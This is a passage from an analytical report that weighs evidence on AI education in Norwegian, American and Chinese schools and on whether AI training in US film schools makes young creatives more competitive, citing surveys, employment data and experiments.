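Marti and her colleagues interviewed 27 head teachers. Many said that pupils had started using AI before their teachers did, often uncritically, which forced the schools to respond. Teachers used it to plan lessons and simplify texts, and some classes used it for creative work such as presentations and music. Few schools taught pupils about AI systematically, and several heads were unsure what pupils ought to learn. Most heads were still optimistic about AI, which surprised the researchers a little, but heads who agreed to be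 interviewed about AI may be more optimistic about it than the average head.

Researchers at the University of Oslo analysed video of 75 Norwegian and English lessons in 20 lower secondary classrooms and found AI in 18% of them, according to Forskning.no's *Forskere har undersøkt hvordan KI brukes i norske klasserom* (2026). Teachers usually took the initiative. One explained that AI gives both right and wrong answers, so pupils need to know enough about a subject to judge them. Another warned that AI doesn't think. The researchers called this healthy scepticism, and it is the best evidence for what Schussler said. But the sample is small, and there is no matching study of American classrooms to show that Norwegian teachers do this more.

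Schussler's praise for the education system is also hard to reconcile with the government's own view of it. Støre justified the AI policy partly by pointing to falling results, and the government said that one in four Norwegian pupils reads below the level that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, considers the minimum for further education and work. In September, *Pisa-nedturen* (Bucher, 2026) reported that the OECD's next round of PISA tests again showed weaker reading among Norwegian 15-year-olds.

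Schussler may have meant something broader, such as adults' general education or their trust in institutions. Norwegian film-makers working today left school before generative AI arrived, so lessons about it can't explain their attitudes.

### What American schools do

On paper, American policy is friendlier to AI than Norway's. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made AI education for young people a national goal. The order created a White House task force and a national AI competition for students, and told the education department to favour AI when awarding grants for teacher training. Federal law prevents Washington from dictating what schools teach, so the order can only encourage AI lessons.

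California passed a law in 2024 that requires the commission advising the state on its curriculum to consider adding AI literacy to the guidance for maths, science and history when each is next revised. The law defines AI literacy as knowing how AI works and how to use it, including its limitations and ethics. That is nearly what Chuang asked for. But the commission only has to consider adding it, and the state revises this guidance so rarely that many current pupils will have left school before anything changes.

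In February 2025 California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT accounts to more than 460,000 students, about two years before South Korea's subscriptions are due to begin. The deal cost about $17 million for 18 months. On similar terms, South Korea's $15.1 million could cover several hundred thousand students. In August 2025 the state of California also made agreements with Google, Microsoft, IBM and Adobe to supply tools and training to schools and colleges. Adobe's programs are standard in design and video editing, so its agreement may matter more to young creatives than anything in the Korean or Norwegian plans.

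In the United States, teaching about AI lags behind its use in schools. RAND, an American research institute, published surveys in September 2025 in which 54% of students and 53% of English, maths and science teachers said they used AI for school. Only 35% of school-district leaders said they trained students to use it, and more than 80% of students said their teachers hadn't explicitly taught them how to use it for schoolwork. An earlier RAND survey found that 48% of districts had given teachers some training on AI by autumn 2024, about twice the share a year earlier.

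These figures support Chuang's complaint that American educators aren't ready, and they are far better evidence for it than a petition. They don't show that the United States is behind the other two countries. Norway's head teachers and the critics of Korean primary schools described the same pattern, in which pupils started using AI and little systematic teaching followed. The percentages can't be used to rank the three countries because researchers in each asked different people different questions.

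Some American educators have chosen to restrict AI. The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools* reports that Berkeley's law school planned to ban it from nearly all graded assignments starting in summer 2026, while still allowing it for research. Law professors who understand AI well may still want to know whether students can write an argument without it.

### The petition

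Chuang's petition is hard to weigh without the school's name or the students' reasons. The students may have wanted to stop classmates from cheating, stop teachers from marking essays with AI, or keep AI out of an art department. Only some of these reasons would involve fear of the technology.

A petition at one of California's roughly 10,000 public schools is only anecdotal evidence, but RAND's surveys suggest that worry about AI is common among American students. In the surveys, 55% of high-school students agreed that greater use of AI would harm students' critical thinking, compared with 22% of district leaders. About half of students were also using AI for school, so many of the worried students were probably users themselves. Misinformation is a poor explanation for the worries of a student who uses a chatbot for essays and suspects that it is making them lazier.

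### China's compulsory lessons

The panel's case would have been stronger if it had discussed Chinese schools. Since September 2025, the city of Beijing has required its primary and secondary schools to teach at least eight hours of AI a year, either as a separate course or within subjects such as science. The national education ministry wants nearly all primary and secondary schools to teach AI by 2030. Under its guidance, young children get simple experience of the technology, students then learn how it works, and older students build projects with it.

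Eight hours a year is less than an hour for each month of school, but over 12 years it would add up to 96 hours. Neither Norway nor the United States guarantees every child anything similar. The United Arab Emirates is also making AI a required part of schooling, according to The Decoder.

China combines these lessons with limits on use. The education ministry's 2025 guidance forbids primary pupils to use open-ended generative tools on their own, so a ten-year-old in Beijing faces a rule much like the one in Oslo. Schools can teach children about AI and still restrict its use, whereas Chuang's argument treats a wish to ban AI as a sign of poor education about it.

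No international test has yet compared what pupils know about AI, so it is unknown whether eight hours a year leaves Chinese children better informed than American ones. The nearest substitute is ICILS, a 2023 study that tested how well pupils in about their eighth year of school could use computers to find, judge and present information. South Korean pupils had the highest average score, and Norwegians also did better than Americans. This gives the panel some support, but the pupils took the test when few schools anywhere were teaching about generative AI, so any advantage came from older computing lessons or from life outside school.

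The OECD plans to include media and AI literacy in the 2029 round of PISA. The results are unlikely to appear before 2030, by which time most of the students who signed the petition will probably have left school.

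## Whether AI training would make young American creatives more competitive

Cheng wrote that attitudes to AI could affect "how competitive the next generation of creatives will be on the global stage". "Competitive" could mean that young Americans get hired, that they can make films without a studio, or that American film and television stay ahead of foreign rivals. AI training might help with one of these but not the others. A graduate who learns to make a film alone may never need an employer, and an American studio could stay ahead of foreign rivals while employing fewer graduates.

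### What film schools teach

Chuang wanted American professors to stop avoiding AI. Many film schools had embraced it well before he spoke. At Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles, Justin Trevor Winters spent a year preparing a course called "Producing and Screenwriting With AI", according to TheWrap's *At Film Schools This Fall, AI Is the Hottest Subject*. The course became the film school's fastest-filling elective. Syracuse University offers "Generative AI Imaging: What Creative Pros Need to Know".

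Students in "AI and the Future of Filmmaking", a course at Emerson College's Los Angeles campus, make a short film. They first have a language model write prompts for other programs. An image generator then produces the opening frame of each shot, and the students arrange these frames into a storyboard. A video model turns each frame into a moving shot, which they regenerate until it suits the film. Their teacher, Stuart Acher, tells them not to let AI write the script because the result will be "junk", according to The Berkeley Beacon's *A look at Emerson’s first generative AI film class one year in*.

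The Savannah College of Art and Design (SCAD) adds similar tools to its classes in virtual production. It also has students stage a sitcom before a live audience and rewrite jokes that don't get laughs. At CalArts, the art school founded by Walt Disney, Douglas Goodwin teaches "AI for Animators" with ComfyUI, a program that lets users choose the model and adjust each stage of the generation process. Filmmaker Magazine's *Transformer Model* reports that he chose ComfyUI partly because students can avoid models trained on copyrighted work.

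There is better evidence for Chuang's claim about what professors know. Richard Litvin, who chairs the AI committee of New York University's undergraduate film programme, told TheWrap that he and his colleagues had realised "we don't know anything about AI". They studied it for a year before planning their first course. D.W. Moffett, SCAD's chair of film and television, thought it "absurd" to assume he would know more than a 24-year-old who was studying AI in depth.

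### Who pays for the tools

Companies that sell AI tools are paying for some of this teaching. Adobe is the founding sponsor of an institute at the USC School of Dramatic Arts that teaches actors to use AI, and is supporting its first two years of workshops and other programmes. Amazon has a generative AI fellowship at UCLA, where six students are using the technology in their thesis films.

Runway (2026) announced in April that it would give access to all its AI tools to students in two of NYU's art and technology programmes and in NYU's Hyper Cinema Lab. Runway's founders studied in one of those programmes and started the company there, so the connection isn't purely commercial. No Film School's *The AI Arms Race Hits Film School* reports that Google's charity, Google.org, gave the Sundance Institute $2 million to train 100,000 artists in AI. That is $20 an artist, enough for an online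 course but not for much individual teaching.

The Ankler's *USC to NYU* calls these deals "seed investment in the next generation of Hollywood creators and executives". Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, has compared the NYU deal to film schools' adoption of Adobe subscriptions. Students who learn Runway will benefit along with the company if it becomes as common as Adobe's editing software, but otherwise they will have spent their time on a product that few employers use.

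*Keep AI out of Tisch* (2026), an editorial in NYU's student newspaper, Washington Square News, objects that Runway may train its software on students' work. It cites a lawsuit alleging that the company collected YouTube videos without their creators' consent, but gives no evidence that Runway will do the same with student films. NYU could settle the question by publishing the terms of the deal.

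A sponsor also has little reason to pay for lessons on when not to use its product. Goodwin's course and SCAD's sitcom exercise are reassuring on this point, because both teach students to choose between methods.

### How students and teachers respond

Chuang mentioned a petition in California, and a similar one at CalArts, in the south of the state, is better documented. After the fashion house Chanel agreed to fund a centre for art and technology there, with AI as one of its subjects, the animation student Niq Ducote organised a petition against the centre. The petition had 486 signatures when Filmmaker Magazine went to press. It cited AI's environmental impact and the use of artists' work without permission, and the film school's dean said students were also worried about jobs.

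Chuang blamed misinformation for such fears, and it played a part in a dispute at Chapman University in California. In spring 2026 the Instagram account of its film school, Dodge College, posted a video in which the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood said she would attend a symposium at the law school. The post drew more than a thousand comments, most of them hostile, and about 500 people signed a petition, *Dodge Off AI*, to have it taken down. The student newspaper, The Panther, reported in *I went to the Tilly Norwood symposium so you didn’t have to* that Norwood appeared only in a music video. One of her producers explained that a real actress had performed the song beneath a digital mask.

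Some students may therefore have overestimated what Norwood could do, but the school's post had encouraged them to. They mainly complained that a school charging them to learn acting had promoted a replacement for actors. Dodge was also offering $40,000 in grants from anonymous donors for student films that used AI.

Students who take AI courses sometimes change their minds. Winters says more than half his students doubted the course would be worth their time, but that the sceptics "became believers". The first time Goodwin taught his class, two of 16 students found a use for AI, and the second time about a third did. Either better tools or better teaching may explain the rise, and most of the second class still didn't plan to use AI in their work.

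Students who learn AI can lose friends. Frank's *AI Wars Hit Film School* reports that Betsy Siegel made her Chapman thesis film with AI, from script to voices, and that about 30 classmates insulted her to her face, but established professionals wrote to ask about her methods. At Emerson, one student showed a final film under a pseudonym and found the teaching useful but "so one-sided". Losing friends at film school matters for careers because young film-makers often find their first collaborators among their classmates.

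Teachers are also divided. Litvin said some of his colleagues saw no good use for AI. Washington Square News reports that contract faculty at NYU's Tisch School of the Arts went on strike with demands that included stronger protection against AI.

### Why American film jobs disappeared

Production jobs in the industry these students hope to join fell by more than 35% across the United States between October 2022 and February 2026. *AI & the Film Industry* (Hannan, 2026), a Duke University article, gives this figure straight after one for Los Angeles County, which makes it look local. The numbers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), which tracks private employment in film and video production.

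| Month | Jobs in film and video production | Context |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Before the strikes |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Last month before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Partial recovery |
| November 2024 | 196,800 | Renewed fall |
| January 2026 | 200,200 | Little change in over a year |
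| February 2026 | 185,200 | Preliminary |

The endpoints make the fall look as large as possible, because October 2022 was the highest month of the decade and the February 2026 figure was preliminary. The fall from October 2022 to January 2026 was 31%, which is still severe.

The timing makes AI an unlikely main cause of the job losses. Almost 56,000 jobs disappeared between October 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and no video model could have replaced a film crew. In 2025, when video models were improving quickly, employment fell only slightly. The bureau attributes part of the decline since 2023 to strikes. Streaming companies had also spent heavily on new programmes and then cut their budgets when subscriptions didn't cover the cost.

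Another reason Los Angeles has lost jobs is that productions have moved away. Its film and sound industries averaged 149,900 jobs in 2022 and 101,100 in 2025, a fall of 33%, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *All Employees* (2026). *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reports a county study which found that cinema film production there fell 52% between 2019 and 2025. The study attributes more than three-quarters of that fall to lost market share, meaning that companies made films elsewhere instead.

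*Creative Disruption* (2026), from the Los Angeles art college Otis, tested whether AI was responsible for California's losses. It used three existing measures of how much of each occupation's work AI could do. Nationally, the most exposed creative occupations, including writers and artists, had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers had lost them. California also had not done worst in the industries most exposed to AI.

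This is good evidence that AI had not already caused most of the losses, but it is less informative about film in 2026. At least two of the three measures fit video models poorly, because one dates from 2021 and another covers language models. The category "writers" also includes many people who have never worked on a script.

### Whether employers want AI skills

Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* (2026) has the best available count of job advertisements. In April 2026, 15% of about 11,300 American ads for creative professionals explicitly asked for AI skills, up from 10% in September 2025. Larger companies asked for them in 18% of their ads, compared with 8% for small businesses.

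The increase is uncertain because Adobe had to change its source of ads from the job sites Indeed, Behance and Dribbble to the data company Revelio Labs. The April figure is more useful on its own. It means 85% of the ads didn't ask for AI, although some employers may have expected it anyway or asked about it at the interview. Of the ads that did ask, only about 100, or 6%, were for animators. Directors and screenwriters rarely find work through job sites, so the count is weak evidence about their prospects.

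Adobe concludes that employers have not made AI a basic requirement, even though it sells AI tools and would benefit if more people thought they needed them. In its survey, however, 77% of people in the United States who were training for creative jobs rated generative AI as extremely or very important to their future careers. Most were switching from other occupations, and over half had no formal creative education, so they weren't typical film students.

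Film schools have more encouraging stories. An agent asked Winters for outstanding students with AI experience. When he suggested talented students who didn't use AI, the agent replied, "I don't care." Winters says his students have found jobs at Luma, Runway, Moonvalley, Adobe, Amazon and Google, among others. Acher says guests at an Emerson showcase offered two students jobs.

AI training clearly helped some of these people. But nearly all the companies Winters named develop or sell AI, so it's unsurprising that they hire students who can use it. He didn't tell TheWrap how many of his students were hired or how the others did. The students who chose a new and controversial course may also have been unusually ambitious, and might have found good jobs without it.

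Even so, the Census Bureau survey that Otis College cites found that 43% of American film and sound-recording businesses used AI, compared with about 20% of all businesses. Some of that use was for email and billing, which people can learn without a film-school course.

### The jobs where beginners learn

Albie Hecht, the former Nickelodeon executive, said at AI on the Lot that people had also feared 3D and computer-generated imagery, and that these later created jobs. Kay reports that Hecht was hiring and expected many of the new jobs to be in Los Angeles. Hecht has one of the series in Amazon's AI fund, so he knows what such productions need but also has an interest in their success.

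Even if his prediction comes true, beginners could be worse off. AI does best at tasks with a clear right answer, such as removing a wire from a shot, labelling footage or tracing around an actor. Studios have traditionally given much of this work to junior staff, who learn the rest of the job by working near experienced people. A video editor told Otis College's researchers that there was no longer a budget for an assistant editor and that managers had suggested AI tools instead. Good AI training might help an editor get a senior job, but they would first need a junior job where they could learn to edit.

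Otis College says junior roles may shrink but that this is "not yet happening at scale". It bases that on just over 20 interviews with people in effects, animation, editing and software, which are too few to measure a trend. Its companion report, Otis College (2026), estimates that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025 while support jobs shrank. That estimate is partly a forecast, and it doesn't separate people by age or seniority, so the total could rise even if companies stopped hiring 22-year-olds.

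There seem to be no public figures on entry-level jobs specifically in American animation, effects or screenwriting. This is a serious gap, because the panel's warning was about the people who would apply for those jobs.

### Whether an early start lasts

Hecht's advice to learn AI quickly makes most sense if early learners stay ahead. Experience does help, since someone who has made ten AI shorts will know which shots a model tends to ruin and how to plan around them. School may also be one of the few places to learn these skills openly. Otis College found that some professionals hide their use of AI because they fear looking expendable, so junior colleagues can't learn from them.

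Bugaj's comparison with CGI suggests a long-lasting lead, but CGI took years to learn. An animator had to model a character in three dimensions and then rig it (build the digital skeleton that makes it move). Hecht told the conference that AI could help animators who didn't know how to do either. If he is right, AI makes it easier to catch up with experts, including experts in AI film-making.

Teachers' experience also suggests that AI training goes out of date quickly. Winters had to rework his new course after a single semester because so many video models had come out. Holly Willis, who teaches AI and film-making at USC, says in *As the Oscars approach, Hollywood grapples with AI’s growing influence on filmmaking* that she plans her class the night before because there are new developments every week. A student who avoided AI until 2026 missed a lot of instruction, but much of it was in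 tools that people no longer use. If a 24-year-old can overtake a department chair with some intensive study, another 24-year-old can probably catch up with the first.

Judgement about film should stay useful for longer. The owner of an effects company told Otis College about a prominent television production that employed 15 artists to correct AI's mistakes, and the expense cancelled out the savings. Those artists needed to see what was wrong with a shot and know how to fix it. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but someone will still have to decide whether a technically perfect shot belongs in the scene.

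The Academy's new rules give writers and actors another reason to learn their craft. The Ankler reports that screenplays at the next Oscars must be "human-authored" and performances "demonstrably performed by humans", so a student who learned only to generate scripts with AI couldn't win an Oscar for screenwriting.

### Experiments on creativity and learning

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in *Science Advances* that tested AI's effect on short fiction. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could get one idea from a language model, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the results. Access to five ideas raised the stories' ratings by about 8% for novelty and 9% for usefulness, which included potential for publication, and the least creative writers gained most.

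The AI-assisted stories were also more alike, by roughly a tenth on the researchers' scale. AI could therefore improve a young writer's script while making it harder to tell apart from other people's. Because AI helped weaker writers more, using it may be a poor way for a strong writer to stand out.

In two experiments with 1,100 participants, published in 2025, Harsh Kumar and colleagues studied how people perform after they stop using AI. The tasks were to invent new uses for everyday objects and to find a word that linked three others. People did better with AI's help. When they later worked alone, those who had practised with it generally did no better than people who had never had it, and sometimes did worse.

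How people use AI for practice seems to greatly affect how much they learn. In another 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave AI to some of nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey while they practised maths. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam that everyone took without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and did not significantly lower exam scores.

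Directing a film isn't much like taking a maths exam, and film-makers will usually be free to use AI at work. None of these experiments followed anyone into a career, and they used older models than students use now. The results still give film schools a good reason to make students attempt a scene themselves before generating it. A course that only has students produce more footage could improve their portfolios without improving their judgement.

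### Making work without a studio

The case for AI training is strongest for people who want to make films on their own. Rita Pereyra, a graduate student at USC, used Adobe's image generator to create a storyboard of more than 100 frames in less than a day. She told Filmmaker Magazine that hiring an artist would have taken much longer, even if she'd had the money. Charlie Fink, who teaches cinematic AI at Chapman, says the episodes he makes for a couple of hundred dollars would once have cost millions.

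Fink argues that this takes no one's job, because nobody would have paid for the conventional version. That is probably true of his episodes but less clearly true of Pereyra's storyboard, which another student might have drawn for a small fee or a credit.

Being able to make a film doesn't mean being able to make a living from it, as the costs of marketing to small audiences suggest. Young film-makers can also work cheaply without AI. "Obsession", a recent horror hit, was a non-union shoot in Los Angeles that cost $750,000, according to Variety's *Hollywood's Mass Exodus* (2026). Los Angeles County has gained market share only in American films with budgets under $20 million. Its share of those that were widely released in cinemas rose from 8.3% in 2019–2021 to 12.3% in 2022–2025, and AI was too weak for most of that period to explain the rise.

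Philip Weinman, a screenwriting student at Chapman, told The Panther that film-making consists of struggling with other people until they find the solution. A student who makes everything alone with AI gets less practice at this. That would be a disadvantage for a student who later wants to direct a crew of 100, but might not matter to one who plans to keep working alone.

### Keeping American film and television ahead

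Most of the work that America is losing goes to cheaper places, and there is little sign that better AI skills attract it. Variety reports that 81 countries use incentives to attract film-makers, and that Britain spent $2.2 billion on film and television subsidies in 2024. Lori McCreary produced "The Gray House", a series about the American Civil War, in Romania for at most two-thirds of what it would have cost in America. Foreign producers often pay less for labour and health insurance too.

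The share of major studios' film cast and crew who worked on productions shot at least partly in the United States fell from 72% to 43%, according to a report commissioned by several unions and described in Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink*. The unions want federal help, so they have reason to stress the decline, but the county's study describes the same shift.

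It may also be slowing. TheWrap's *US Finally Stems the Bleeding in Film Production* (2026) reports that American production spending was about level in the first quarter of 2026, at $3.8 billion. However, *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports that location filming in Los Angeles fell another 4.8% in the third quarter despite larger state tax incentives, and that production spending was also falling internationally.

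AI training could help if it made labour a smaller part of the budget. Suppose a series would cost $10 million to make in Los Angeles, including $6 million for labour, and $7 million abroad, including $3.5 million for labour. If AI halved labour costs only in Los Angeles, the series would cost the same in either place. If AI halved them in both, the foreign version would still be cheaper, but the difference would fall from $3 million to $1.75 million. Some producers might then decide that travelling wasn't worth it.

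That would keep more productions in the United States by employing fewer people on each one. Good film schools alone would not be enough to achieve this, because foreign crews can learn the same tools, some of them at American schools. NYU's virtual production course, for example, has students from around the world. American companies such as Runway will also sell to a studio in Mumbai as readily as to one in Burbank.

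### What data would settle the argument

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of film graduates' careers. Comparing those who chose an AI course with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups may differ in other ways. Winters' course suggests a way around this. If a popular elective has more applicants than places, a school could admit students by lottery and follow the careers of both those who got in and those who didn't.

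Researchers would need to know who had paid film work after two years and after five, how much they earned, and whether they had moved beyond junior jobs. They should also record who learned AI after graduating. If those people soon caught up, an early start would matter much less than the panel thought. Independent judges could compare work that both groups made with and without AI, to test whether the training had weakened or improved other skills.

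The study would need about 390 students in each group to reliably detect a rise in employment from 50% to 60%. Goodwin's first class had 16, so several schools would have to pool their results.

Payroll records from studios and effects companies could show sooner whether AI is reducing junior jobs, if they separated assistants from senior staff and included the date each company adopted AI. If companies that adopted AI cut assistant jobs much faster than similar companies that didn't, teaching students to use AI would do little to make up for losing the jobs where they used to learn the rest of the work.
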